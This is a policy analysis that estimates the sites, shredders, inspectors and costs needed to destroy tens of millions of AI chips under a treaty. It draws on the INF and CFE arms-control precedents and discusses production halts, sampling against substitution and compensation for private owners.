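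Checking compliance is the main difficulty. Scher acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish benign from dangerous AI work. Inspectors would also need access to buildings full of commercial and government secrets for as long as the agreement lasted. Protecting secrets made up almost the whole cost of setting up monitoring at the Magna rocket plant, and a cloud company's data centers hold the private data of millions of customers. The INF and CFE treaties offer little guidance here, because neither tried to control what a country did with the weapons it was allowed to keep.

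Switching chips off is a middle course between destroying them and leaving them in use. It is quick and cheap, and inspectors can verify it by monitoring the power supply or sealing the racks. It is also reversible, which appeals to governments that expect safety research to succeed within a few years or that doubt the other side will keep its word. The CFE Treaty had a similar rule for tanks. Each group of states could own 20,000 but keep only 16,500 in active units, with the rest in designated storage sites.

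Reversibility is also the main objection, because a government that left the agreement could have its chips running again within days or weeks. Replacing destroyed chips would take years if the chip factories had also closed. Somebody would have to guard the idle machines, which would wear out more slowly than machines in use and would not become obsolete with no new chips on the market.

The third alternative is to halt production and leave existing chips alone. Inspectors would have far fewer places to watch, because a few companies, above all TSMC in Taiwan, make nearly all advanced chips. The INF Treaty's production ban and plant monitoring are a direct precedent. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an Nvidia chip at three to six years, so most of those sold by the end of 2026 would normally be out of service by about 2032. However, owners who could not buy replacements would repair their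 chips and use them sparingly, and some would probably last much longer.

No government has adopted such a halt. The closest American proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Sanders introduced in March 2026. It would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. This would slow chip installation in the United States, but manufacturers could still make chips and sell them abroad.

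The number of chips left to destroy would depend heavily on when production stopped. A halt at the end of 2024 would have left roughly 7 million H100-equivalents, compared with around 50 million two years later. Destroying chips without halting production would achieve little, because in late 2026 the industry was adding about 8 to 10 million H100-equivalents every quarter. At that rate, it could replace everything that existed at the end of 2025 in about six to eight months.

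## Sites, days and inspectors needed to destroy millions of accelerators

In the INF Treaty's first year, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 1,269 missiles. At that pace, destroying 10 million AI chips would take about 7,900 years. At the CFE states' average of about 15,000 weapons a year, it would take about 660 years. The real stock is roughly three times as large, at 30 million chips, allowing for some old ones having already been scrapped. Destroying that many would take about 24,000 years at the INF pace and 2,000 years at the CFE pace.

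These numbers are unsuitable for planning. They are based on the time it takes to destroy a missile or a tank, but a chip contains no fuel or explosives and a worker can lift it with one hand. The maximum pace used is also that of the 1990s, which mostly reflected deadlines and budgets.

### The same calculation by weight

The tanks that the CFE states reduced weighed about 770,000 tonnes. The world stock of thirty million AI chips weighs less than that, at 490,000 to 570,000 tonnes including servers and racks. The chips on their plug-in cards weigh 36,000 tonnes, as much as 900 tanks.

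Countries eliminated about 630 tonnes of tanks a day over 40 months under the CFE treaty. At that rate, destroying 30 million accelerator cards would take two months, and destroying the complete servers that hold them would take two to two and a half years.

This estimate is probably too optimistic. The crews at Buccino made a few cuts in each tank and left most of the steel intact. Forty tonnes of AI racks hold more than 2,000 chips, and crews would have to break every one. A better estimate has to start from how fast machines can break up small, dense electronic parts.

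### How fast shredders work

Published rates for destroying AI accelerators are hard to find, but companies already destroy hard drives in bulk. *In a Circular Economy, Hard Drives Could Have Multiple Lives*, from the US government laboratory NREL, estimates that 20 million to 70 million drives reach the end of their lives in the United States each year. Most come from data centers and go into shredders. US recyclers may therefore already shred about as many drives each year as there are AI chips in the world.

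Many of those drives still work. According to TechSpot's *Tech companies destroy millions of reusable storage devices every year*, companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Google replace their storage hardware every four or five years and shred the old devices because a data leak could anger regulators and customers. These three companies, which are also among the largest owners of AI chips, therefore already have a routine for destroying working hardware.

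NSA (2025), the US National Security Agency's list of machines approved for destroying data, requires them either to grind a hard drive into pieces of 2 millimeters or less, or to bend or punch its platters, in which case the owner must also demagnetize them. A chip treaty would not need to require such fine grinding, because an AI chip only has to stop computing, and a crack through the silicon would normally ruin it.

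Ordinary drive shredders may not cut finely enough, though. Many produce strips 1.5 inches (38 millimeters) wide, and the silicon in an H100 is only about 26 by 31 millimeters, so it could pass through in one piece. Silicon is brittle and would probably crack, but inspectors would want smaller fragments.

Three kinds of machine give a plausible range of speeds:

- **Low:** A shredder from SEM, an American manufacturer, grinds up to 60 solid-state drives an hour to 2 millimeters with their casings on.
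- **Middle:** SEM's *HDD Destruction Solutions* lists a machine that shreds up to 800 large data center drives an hour and also accepts circuit boards. Recycling Today describes another, from the Austrian company Untha, that handles a tonne of small electrical scrap an hour and leaves 15-millimeter pieces. At 1.2 kilograms per card, that is about 830 chips. The middle case uses 400 an hour, half of the SEM figure, to allow for jams, worn blades and gaps in feeding.
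- **High:** ABB's *swissRTec’s recycling plants recover valuable materials from e-waste* describes mills that process one to six tonnes of circuit boards and similar scrap an hour. Six tonnes would be 5,000 cards. These mills take material that another machine has already shredded, so each line would need both.

The high case is an upper limit because the makers' top speeds are hard to reach. Andritz's *Recycling solutions for electrical and electronic scrap* advertises plants that process 2 to 15 tonnes an hour, but Recycling International (2024) reports that a French line could process only two tonnes an hour before its owner rebuilt it.

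### Sites and days

A simple model turns these speeds into a timetable:

days = chips ÷ (sites × lines per site × chips per line per day)

A line is one shredder or mill with its crew. In the middle case, a line running one eight-hour shift a day destroys 3,200 chips a day. Twenty sites with two lines each would destroy 30 million chips in 30,000,000 ÷ (20 × 2 × 3,200) = 234 working days. The table also shows how many lines each case requires to meet a deadline, assuming 300 working days a year.

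| Case | Chips per line per day | Working days with 40 lines | Lines for a one-year deadline | Lines for a three-year deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 480 | 1,563 | 209 | 70 |
| Middle | 3,200 | 234 | 32 | 11 |
| High | 40,000 | 19 | 3 | 1 |

Destruction looks manageable even in the low case. If 11 states each ran 20 sites, the CFE Treaty's limit per state, with one slow shredder at each site, they could destroy the whole stock in a year.

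The model assumes that the machines run every working day, but the saws at Davis-Monthan seem to have run on less than 4 percent of days. If chip shredders ran as rarely, a one-year deadline would need about 700 middle-case lines instead of 32. That is still only a few hundred machines, but the increase shows that the timetable depends more on steady deliveries and the presence of inspectors than on shredding speed.

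### Getting chips to the shredder

Workers would first have to take the chips out of their servers, which would probably take much more labor than shredding them. This means disconnecting each server, draining any liquid cooling, unscrewing the heat sinks and lifting out the modules. If this takes one worker ten minutes per chip, 30 million chips would take 625,000 working days, or about 2,100 workers for a year. At 30 minutes per chip, it would take about 6,300 workers for a year. Both times are guesses, but a company with experienced technicians could measure how long its own removals take in an afternoon.

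Shredding whole servers would avoid this work but multiply the tonnage. Destroying 490,000 to 570,000 tonnes in a year would take about 100 to 120 shredding lines that each handle two tonnes an hour, or 14 to 16 that each handle 15 tonnes an hour.

Some recycling machines would also be unsuitable. Andritz designed its shredder to separate products gently into components, leaving batteries and capacitors whole. A processor package might survive too, so the boards would need a second machine. Owners would also lose the racks and other reusable parts.

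Chips have an advantage over missiles here because the shredder can be brought to them. The SEM machine assumed in the middle case is mobile and has a 10-horsepower motor, according to SEM's *NSA Listed Enterprise Drives*, so it needs less power than an eight-chip AI server. Two of these machines could destroy the 200,000 chips of a data center like Colossus in about 31 working days without any chip leaving the site.

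Bringing machines to every small data center would be less practical. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, countries would instead consolidate their chips into fewer monitored facilities if the treaty's oversight body asked them to. Inspectors might, for example, need to be able to reach each facility within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. The owner would have to give at least 14 days' notice before moving chips, about half the INF Treaty's usual notice for an elimination.

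The INF Treaty began with a similar consolidation of shorter-range missiles, but moving chips creates opportunities to divert some. At large data centers, shredding them on site is probably safer.

### The order of destruction

Chips differ so much in computing power that the order in which they are destroyed matters almost as much as the total time. The sales table in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* includes about 2.4 million TPU v5e chips, a small Google model sold from late 2022 to early 2025, with a combined computing power of less than 500,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia had sold about 2.5 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, with a combined computing power of about 6.4 million H100-equivalents.

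Either group would take 40 middle-case lines about 20 working days. Destroying the Blackwells would remove almost 14 times as much computing power.

Owners who could choose the order would probably destroy their old chips first, as Germany did with its T-55 tanks. If a CFE-style schedule required them to destroy 25 percent of their chips by a certain date, they could meet that first target while keeping nearly all their computing power. A chip treaty could prevent this by setting interim limits in H100-equivalents, much as the INF Treaty set interim limits in warheads.

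### Checking what goes into the machine

A cheating owner could shred an old or broken chip under a new chip's label and keep the new one. The cryptographic keys inside recent Nvidia chips make this harder, because software can use them to confirm the identity of every chip in a running data center within minutes. Inspectors would then have to make sure that the same chips reach the shredder, either by having someone watch the line or by using seals and cameras between the server and the shredder.

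Crushing might let inspectors use the cheaper CFE method of checking items only before and after destruction. The SEM list includes a hard drive crusher with an NSA durability rating of 204 drives an hour. If a similar machine could punch through the silicon of an AI chip and leave the label on its board readable, inspectors could record the labels beforehand and check the crushed boards weeks later. At 1,632 chips a day each, 62 crushers would be enough for a one-year program. Engineers would first have to show that nobody could repair or reuse any valuable part of a crushed chip, including its memory. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes memory as the chip's most expensive component.

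If 1 percent of the stock had already failed, there would be 300,000 chips that inspectors could check only by their labels. Scher and colleagues would treat a broken chip as a working one until the oversight body had certified its destruction, so that owners could not claim that missing chips had broken.

### What 300 random checks can detect

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip by hand to make cheating risky. If they pick chips at random from a large batch, the chance that they miss every fake is:

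(1 − share of fakes) ^ number of checks

If 1 percent of the chips are fake, 299 checks bring the chance of missing every fake just below 5 percent. The number of checks needed hardly depends on batch size, so about 300 are enough for 10,000 chips or for 10 million.

One percent of 10 million chips is 100,000, and 1 percent of the present stock is 300,000, more than Colossus held. MIRI worries about a few tens of thousands of undeclared chips, so inspectors would need to detect shares much smaller than 1 percent.

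| Share of fakes | Fakes among 30 million chips | Checks for a 95 percent chance of finding one | Checks for a 99 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 300,000 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1 percent | 30,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01 percent | 3,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Even 46,000 checks is few compared with 30 million. But the calculation is valid only if inspectors sample at random from the whole world stock, and in practice they would see one batch at a time in different countries.

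Suppose instead that inspectors check 300 chips in every batch of 10,000, or 3 percent of everything. That makes 900,000 checks. A country that slipped 100 fakes into its batches would have about a 95 percent chance of being caught, however it spread them out. Finding no fakes would be very strong evidence against large-scale substitution, provided that the inspectors chose the chips themselves and the owner couldn't predict their choices.

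A single failed check would still need an explanation. Labels fall off and repair shops swap parts, so a program with 30 million items would produce many harmless discrepancies, like the turretless personnel carriers at Trencin. Inspectors would need an agreed way to resolve them quickly, or work at the sites would stop while diplomats argued.

### How many inspectors

Inspection took about seven inspector-days per weapon under INF and up to 0.9 under CFE. These rates give an upper range, and the other rows below assume methods better suited to chips.

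| Method | Inspector-days for 30 million chips | On duty for a one-year program | On duty for a three-year program |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF effort per item | 210 million | 700,000 | 233,000 |
| CFE effort per item | 27 million | 90,000 | 30,000 |
| Five-minute check of every chip | 312,500 | 1,040 | 350 |
| Two CFE-style visits to each batch of 10,000 | 108,000 | 360 | 120 |
| Ten inspectors at every middle-case line | 94,000 | 310 | 100 |
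| Five-minute check of 3 percent of chips | 9,400 | 31 | 10 |

The two treaty rates of inspection time per item are far too high for chips, because a team's time depended mostly on the length of its visit rather than the number of items. A CFE team that spent two days on 40 tanks could check 10,000 chips in the same time by sampling them.

A reasonable plan would be to monitor each line constantly and check the 3 percent sample. In the middle case, that takes about 340 inspectors on duty for a year. Doubling that number to allow for preparation and rest, as the Congressional Budget Office did, gives a staff of nearly 700, compared with OSIA's 517 in 1991. Checking every chip by hand would take about 2,100 people on the same basis, which is expensive but possible.

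Slow machines would require many more inspectors. In the low case, a one-year program needs 209 lines, and ten inspectors at each would mean almost 2,100 on duty and a total staff of over 4,000. Governments could save more inspectors by buying faster shredders than by sampling fewer chips.

Inspectors might be busiest during the baseline inspections, before any destruction began. If the world's AI chips are in 2,000 buildings and ten inspectors spend two days in each, these inspections would take 40,000 inspector-days. Finishing them in the 60 days that the INF Treaty allowed would require about 670 inspectors at once, twice as many as would be needed to watch the shredders. The CFE Treaty's 120 days would halve that number. Nobody knows how many buildings there are, and the estimate rises in proportion to their number.

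### Chips that never reach a shredder

Random checks can catch a dummy in a batch but not a working chip in an undeclared warehouse. The comparison with tanks is weakest here, because a tank weighs 40 tonnes and usually belongs to an army, while a card worth tens of thousands of dollars fits in a suitcase.

A program could destroy every declared chip in the world and still miss large numbers of smuggled ones. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. That median is roughly a third of all the computing power in the country and slightly more than SpaceXAI was using that December.

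Power consumption limits how hidden chips can be used. An H100 draws about 700 watts, and a data center uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, according to Epoch AI. Running 660,000 H100s in one place would take about 900 megawatts, three times what Colossus needed, and would be very hard to conceal. Anyone hiding that many chips would have to scatter them, which would make a large training run slower and more difficult but would also make the chips harder to find.

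Hidden chips would also stay useful for longer than chips do today. Epoch AI finds that the last leading AI model trained on a given chip typically appears 3.9 years after the chip's release, because developers move on to better hardware. If production stopped, they would have no better hardware to move to. A secret stock of H100s that was unimpressive in 2026 could be among the most powerful in the world after the others had been destroyed.

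The best way to find undeclared chips is probably to compare the number that manufacturers sold with the number that inspectors have certified as destroyed, then ask each buyer about the difference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists a related method, in which firms document every time components are transferred or stored along the supply chain.

For chips sold before such records began, the numbers would never balance exactly, because companies have thrown some away without keeping proof. Hungary had records for its missing breech blocks, but few companies have a reason to keep records of dead graphics cards. A gap of 1 percent would be 300,000 chips, and inspectors could not tell which had been scrapped and which were in a warehouse.

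Inspection would be easier because most chips are in the data centers of a few large companies, which could not easily hide them. But about a fifth of the computing power sold by the end of 2025 was not in operation. Suppliers count a chip as sold when they deliver it, sometimes to a firm that assembles servers, and Epoch AI says the chip may not be in use until weeks or months later. Inspectors would therefore have to visit warehouses and assembly plants as well as data centers.

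Private ownership could delay destruction of the declared chips too, because cloud companies, their lenders and their joint-venture partners can go to court. The dispute over the Black Sea Fleet's weapons held up 1,228 reductions for more than a year, while the shredders could destroy that many chips in an afternoon.

### Destroying chips while factories make more

The calculations so far assume that nobody makes any new chips. If production continues, the time needed depends on the difference between two rates:

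days = stock ÷ (chips destroyed per day − chips made per day)

In the third quarter of 2025, the five largest designers sold about 2.7 million chips, or 29,000 a day, according to Epoch AI's sales table. Estimates for late 2026 are similar, at around 30,000 a day.

| Program | Chips destroyed per calendar day | If production stops | If production continues at 30,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year | 82,000 | 12 months | 19 months |
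| Three-year | 27,400 | 36 months | Never finishes |

The three-year program would destroy 30 million chips and leave about 33 million at the end. Total computing power would also increase. If crews destroyed the oldest chips first, all the remaining chips would be new. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, they would provide about 80 million H100-equivalents, up from about 50 million at the start. A program that copied the CFE schedule would fall behind production even sooner. By month 16, it would have destroyed a quarter of the stock, or 7.5 million chips, while factories would have made about 15 million.

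Output could also rise. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in September 2026 that the company could ship "significantly more" chips but was unsure that customers would install them on time (Millward 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*).

About a dozen middle-case shredders could destroy all the world's new chips as fast as companies make them, but making chips only to shred them would make no sense. A destruction program would therefore need a halt in production, or at least a strict cap, before its first deadline.

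Inspectors could enforce a halt at relatively few places: TSMC's factories and those of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which make most of the special memory that AI chips need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes monitoring chip factories continuously with inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits. With 30 inspectors per plant, as at Votkinsk, 20 chip and memory plants would need 600 inspectors, almost twice as many as would be on duty at the shredding lines in the middle case.

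The halt would have to include China's separate supply chain. Huawei sold about 200,000 AI chips a quarter in 2025, according to Epoch AI, equal to about 130,000 H100s. If Huawei's factories alone kept running at that rate, the three-year program would take three months longer. But China would be adding about half a million H100-equivalents a year while every other country's stock shrank, and the United States would probably not accept that for long.

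## What destroying the chips would cost and who would pay

Removing and shredding 30 million AI chips would cost about a billion dollars, but the chips themselves are worth several hundred billion. Published estimates of either figure are hard to find, so the figures below are rough calculations from treaty records, chip prices and company accounts, in today's dollars unless stated otherwise.

| Cost | Estimate for 30 million chips |
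|---|---|
| Removing and shredding the chips | $0.5 billion to $1.5 billion, once |
| Inspecting data centers and shredding lines | $0.4 billion to $0.7 billion, once |
| Monitoring chip factories | $0.6 billion to $2.5 billion a year |
| Value of the chips | $370 billion to $520 billion, once |
| Income from using the chips | At least $110 billion to $210 billion a year |

The last two rows overlap. A company pays $40,000 for a chip because it expects to earn more than that from using it, so adding the chip's value to the lost income would count much of the loss twice.

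### Pricing destruction by item, weight or labor

The United States paid about $8,500 for each weapon it destroyed under the CFE Treaty. At that price, destroying 10 million chips would cost $85 billion and destroying 30 million would cost $255 billion, in 1992 dollars.

Applying the same contract's price by weight gives a much lower estimate. An M-47 tank weighs about 45 tonnes, so the price was about $190 per tonne. At that rate, destroying ten million chips on plug-in cards, which weigh 12,000 tonnes in total, would cost $2.3 million, or 23 cents each. The per-item estimate is about 37,000 times higher because that many cards weigh as much as one tank.

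The price per item can't be used for chips, because breaking a 1.2-kilogram card doesn't take $8,500 worth of labor. The price per tonne is closer to the cost of running a shredder, but it understates the total cost because it leaves out the work of removing every chip from its server.

Labor time is a better basis for estimating the cost. If removing a chip takes 10 to 30 minutes, removing 30 million would take 5 million to 15 million hours. At an assumed $60 an hour, including overheads, the labor would cost $300 million to $900 million. American shredding firms typically charge about $5 to $20 to destroy a hard drive and certify the destruction, and less for large batches. The same price per chip would add $150 million to $600 million, for a total of $450 million to $1.5 billion, or $15 to $50 per chip.

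Even at the per-tonne cost of destroying missiles, this figure would not rise very far. The Army's Pershing missiles cost about $42,000 per tonne to eliminate, in 1990 dollars. At that rate, destroying 36,000 tonnes of cards would cost just under $4 billion today. Building 20 dedicated sites could add $0.5 billion to $5 billion today, based on the Congressional Budget Office's figure of $10 million to $100 million per site in 1990 dollars. Using mobile shredders at the data centers would avoid most of the cost of those sites.

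Destroying the chips faster would also be affordable. The contractor in Italy charged about 22 percent more to work about 21 percent faster. If the price of shredding chips also rose in proportion to speed, finishing in one year instead of three would raise a $1 billion bill to $3 billion. This estimate extrapolates far from one small contract, but the surcharge would have to be enormous to be significant compared with the value of the chips.

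### Inspection

The treaty programs suggest that inspection would cost several times as much as shredding. Under the INF Treaty, the Congressional Budget Office expected the other one-time costs to total about three to four and a half times the cost of destroying American missiles. Under the CFE Treaty, the United States spent six times as much on inspection as on destruction. For a $1 billion shredding program, these ratios imply a further $3 billion to $6 billion.

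Both ratios are too high for the shredding lines themselves, because the United States destroyed few CFE weapons and the INF ratio includes research and the cost of setting up factory monitoring. Estimating the cost from the number of inspectors gives a lower figure. At the Congressional Budget Office's rates, a military inspector would cost about $625 a day today and a private contractor about $1,250. The host would also supply an escort team about as large as the inspection team.

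On those terms, keeping 340 inspectors on duty at the shredding lines for a year would cost $255 million to $510 million. This includes escorts and doubles the number of days to allow for preparation and rest. Baseline inspections of 2,000 buildings would add $100 million to $200 million. These figures exclude travel.

Monitoring the chip factories would be the larger expense. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that monitoring one missile plant abroad and hosting inspectors at another would cost the United States $30 million to $50 million a year. That is roughly what both sides together would spend on a single plant, since it covers one side's costs as both inspector and host. Recorded spending was only $12.4 million a year in 1989 dollars. At these rates, monitoring 20 chip and memory plants would cost about $0.6 billion to $2.5 billion a year in today's dollars for as long as the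 production halt lasts.

Protecting trade secrets could cost even more. If protecting them at each of 20 plants cost as much as the United States spent on secrecy around the Magna rocket plant, the total would be about $5 billion today.

Governments might refuse factory monitoring. According to the Congressional Budget Office, the CFE negotiators considered and dropped it, mainly because it would have exposed European countries' technical secrets and arms exports to inspectors, while factories in the United States and Canada lay outside the treaty area. Taiwan and South Korea, which have most of the relevant plants, could make a similar complaint.

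### What the installed chips are worth

Chip prices vary widely. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the average price of an H100 or H200 at about $31,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, and that of a Blackwell chip in a GB200 system at $33,000 to $42,000. Google paid its supplier only about $2,700 for each TPU v5e, excluding its own design costs, according to Epoch AI's sales table.

Multiplying 30 million chips by a typical Nvidia price would therefore overstate their value. Adding up what buyers paid each year is safer. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products was $11.3 billion in its fiscal year ending January 2023, $38.9 billion the next year and $102.3 billion the year after, according to Epoch AI. Other designers' chips added roughly $3 billion in 2023 and a little over $20 billion in 2024.

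The totals for the last two years are less certain. Nvidia took in $111 billion from computing products in the nine months to October 2025. Adding a final quarter of growing sales and other designers' chips probably brings the year's total to about $200 billion. For 2026, assume that Nvidia's data center business took in an average of 75 percent of its latest quarterly revenue of $107.6 billion each quarter, and that the usual 80 to 85 percent of this was for computing hardware. Buyers would then have paid Nvidia about $260 billion to $275 billion, and chips from other designers would bring the total to around $300 billion.

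These chips have since lost some of their value. The simplest method is to write off an equal share of the price each year:

value left = price paid × (1 − age ÷ useful life)

Companies' annual reports tend toward the longer end of Epoch AI's range of three to six years. Alphabet and Microsoft have depreciated servers over six years, and Meta over five and a half. In 2025, Amazon shortened the depreciation period for some of its servers from six years to five because of the pace of AI development.

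The last column of the table uses replacement cost instead. According to Epoch AI, the computing power a dollar buys has doubled roughly every 2.5 years, so a buyer could match the performance of a 2.5-year-old chip for about half its original price. The table assumes that each year's chips were on average six months old at the end of that year.

| Year of sale | Paid for chips, billions | Value left, three-year life | Value left, six-year life | Replacement cost |
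|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $12 | $0 | $3 | $3 |
| 2023 | $42 | $0 | $18 | $16 |
| 2024 | $125 | $21 | $73 | $63 |
| 2025 | $200 | $100 | $150 | $132 |
| 2026 | $300 | $250 | $275 | $261 |
| Total | $679 | $371 | $519 | $475 |

The choice of method matters less than the estimate for 2026 sales, because sales in the last two years account for almost three-quarters of the stock's value.

Owners would also lose much of what they spent on servers and networks. An eight-chip H100 server costs about 38 percent more than its chips, according to one breakdown that Epoch AI cites. If everything else in the server became worthless, the loss would rise to between $510 billion and $720 billion. But some of that equipment would still be useful, and the buildings and their power connections could serve other kinds of computing.

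The American INF missile programs had cost about $6 billion, or less than $20 billion in today's money. The AI chips are worth roughly 20 times as much or more, and almost all of them belong to companies that still want to use them.

### Defense savings and lost income

The Congressional Budget Office expected the START and CFE treaties together to reduce American defense spending by at least $9 billion a year from its 1990 level. That was about 3 percent of the defense budget and is worth around $22 billion in today's money.

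Most of the savings would come from disbanding the units that used the weapons. The Congressional Budget Office assumed that the Army would give up two of its nearly five armored divisions in Europe and the Air Force two of its roughly eight fighter wings there. Together, these units had more than 80,000 personnel. Older nuclear missiles, bombers and submarines would also be retired. One-time costs under the two treaties would be at most $2.6 billion, less than the full savings over four months.

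The treaties might cost more than they saved in the first year or two, and the full savings could take about five years to arrive. The Congressional Budget Office also acknowledged that with the Soviet threat fading, some or all of the cuts might have happened without treaties. But it doubted that without them the Soviet Union would have destroyed thousands of tanks or the United States would have made such large cuts.

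The nearest equivalent saving for chips is the electricity they would no longer use. AI data centers had tens of gigawatts of power capacity by late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Running 30 gigawatts all year at an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour costs about $21 billion, about the same as the defense savings in today's money. But unlike an idle tank division, the chips earn money, and their owners pay for the electricity because the chips bring in more than they cost to run.

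Owners have to earn about $110 billion to $210 billion a year to recover the price of their chips over three to six years, and more to cover electricity, staff and profit. Developers that rent chips from them would also lose income. Chips and computing time make up 54 to 62 percent of total spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI has a breakdown, and much of the rest pays for work that depends on them. Customers would lose whatever AI is worth to them beyond what they pay for it.

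Anyone who expects superintelligence to kill billions of people would think destroying the chips well worth a loss of several hundred billion dollars, but someone who thinks the risk is small, or that monitoring could control it, would see that loss as a strong reason to leave the chips alone.

### Each government pays for its own

Under both treaties, each state generally paid to destroy its own weapons. This avoids bargaining between governments over the bill and gives each one a reason to look for cheaper methods. The cost would be small for the countries with the most AI chips, since shredding the world's entire stock would cost about as much as Nvidia's data center business takes in as revenue each day.

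Countries may not carry out treaty duties that nobody funds. Under the CFE treaty, Belarus and Russia both said they could not afford their obligations, which they put at only $33 million and about $20 million, respectively. A country with few chips could make the same claim, and a few tens of thousands of surviving chips could matter more than a few hundred obsolete tanks.

Following the treaties' rule would also leave open who bears the loss of the chips themselves, because the rule covered weapons that governments already owned. A government could pay for the shredding and leave companies to absorb the loss of their chips. That would cost taxpayers the least, but it would give owners strong reasons to go to court, lobby for exemptions and hide chips.

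### Compensation for private owners

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". This normally means the fair market value of the property and does not cover the owner's wider business losses. Alphabet might therefore recover the value of its chips but not the profits from the services that ran on them.

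The US government must pay for private property it takes, but it is uncertain whether this rule would apply to an order to destroy chips. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers when it required them to hand over part of their crop, confirming that the rule protects movable goods as well as land. Chip owners would argue that an order to destroy a working chip deprives them of it as completely as handing it over would.

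The government could reply that it was preventing a public danger. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia order landowners to cut down cedars that carried a disease of apple trees. The owners received the cost of removing the trees but nothing for their value. A court that followed this case might make the government pay only for shredding the chips.

The US government ordered owners of bump stocks, which make rifles fire faster, to destroy or surrender them without payment. A federal appeals court rejected the owners' claims for compensation in 2021 because the law against machine guns had already limited their rights when they bought the devices. No similar law covered AI chips when companies bought them, so the case gives the government only limited support for destroying chips without compensation.

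If the US government had to compensate the owners, it would owe about $270 billion to $375 billion, assuming that the 72 percent of computing power located in the country also accounts for 72 percent of the chips' value. It could also choose to pay without waiting for the courts. Compensation would shift the economic loss from the owners to taxpayers without increasing it.

Payment would encourage owners to declare their chips honestly, and could even bring out smuggled chips if governments offered an amnesty. Epoch AI's estimate for China is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost about $16.5 billion to buy back at about $25,000 each. Sellers would probably demand more once new chips were no longer available.

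Compensation is expensive, however, and promising it could make the problem worse. Companies that expected a full refund might rush to buy chips, since they would risk little. The government could limit this by announcing a cut-off date and a list of prices that fall with a chip's age, as long as the courts accepted the prices as fair.

The arms treaties offer little precedent for payments on this scale. The Congressional Budget Office expected inspections under a future chemical weapons convention to require payments to private companies for lost output. It put that treaty's total recurring cost to the United States at no more than about $500 million a year. But those payments would have covered short interruptions in production, and the owners would have kept their factories.

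### A common fund

NATO members had a shared fund for their CFE equipment, and GAO reports that the American money went mostly to contracts for preparing, shipping, inspecting, repairing and destroying it. Belarus's proposal for a wider fund got little support.

A fund of $1 billion to $2 billion could cover shredding and inspection worldwide. Countries could then no longer use lack of money as an excuse, as Belarus did, and paying for one stubborn country's program would cost the others very little. The fund could also pay for monitoring in Taiwan and South Korea, since every member would benefit from a production halt there.

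Paying for the chips themselves from a common fund makes less sense. Other countries would object to reimbursing some of the world's richest companies, and if each country contributed in proportion to its chips, the United States would mostly be paying itself. A fund also has to collect its money in time, and the aid promised to Belarus came late.

### Waiting until the chips lose value

If companies stopped making chips at the end of 2026, accountants who assume chips last six years would reduce the value of the existing chips from about $520 billion to $185 billion by the end of 2029. Those who assume three years would write it down to zero. Governments could then destroy the chips for little more than the cost of shredding them.

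The market price of old chips would probably fall much more slowly, because no better chips would be arriving to replace them. A shortage could even raise it. Owners would also keep running the chips in the meantime, when supporters of destruction most want them out of use. Switching the chips off first would prevent this, but the owners would immediately lose the income from them.

Without a halt, each year of delay would raise the cost of compensation by roughly $90 billion to $190 billion, and by far more if sales kept growing. Companies were buying about $300 billion worth of chips a year in 2026, while the existing stock was losing $110 billion to $210 billion a year in value.

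Governments could reduce the early cost by starting with the oldest chips, since those from 2022 and 2023 are worth at most about $21 billion. But more than 80 percent of the stock's value is in chips from 2025 and 2026, which would be the most important to destroy under a treaty.
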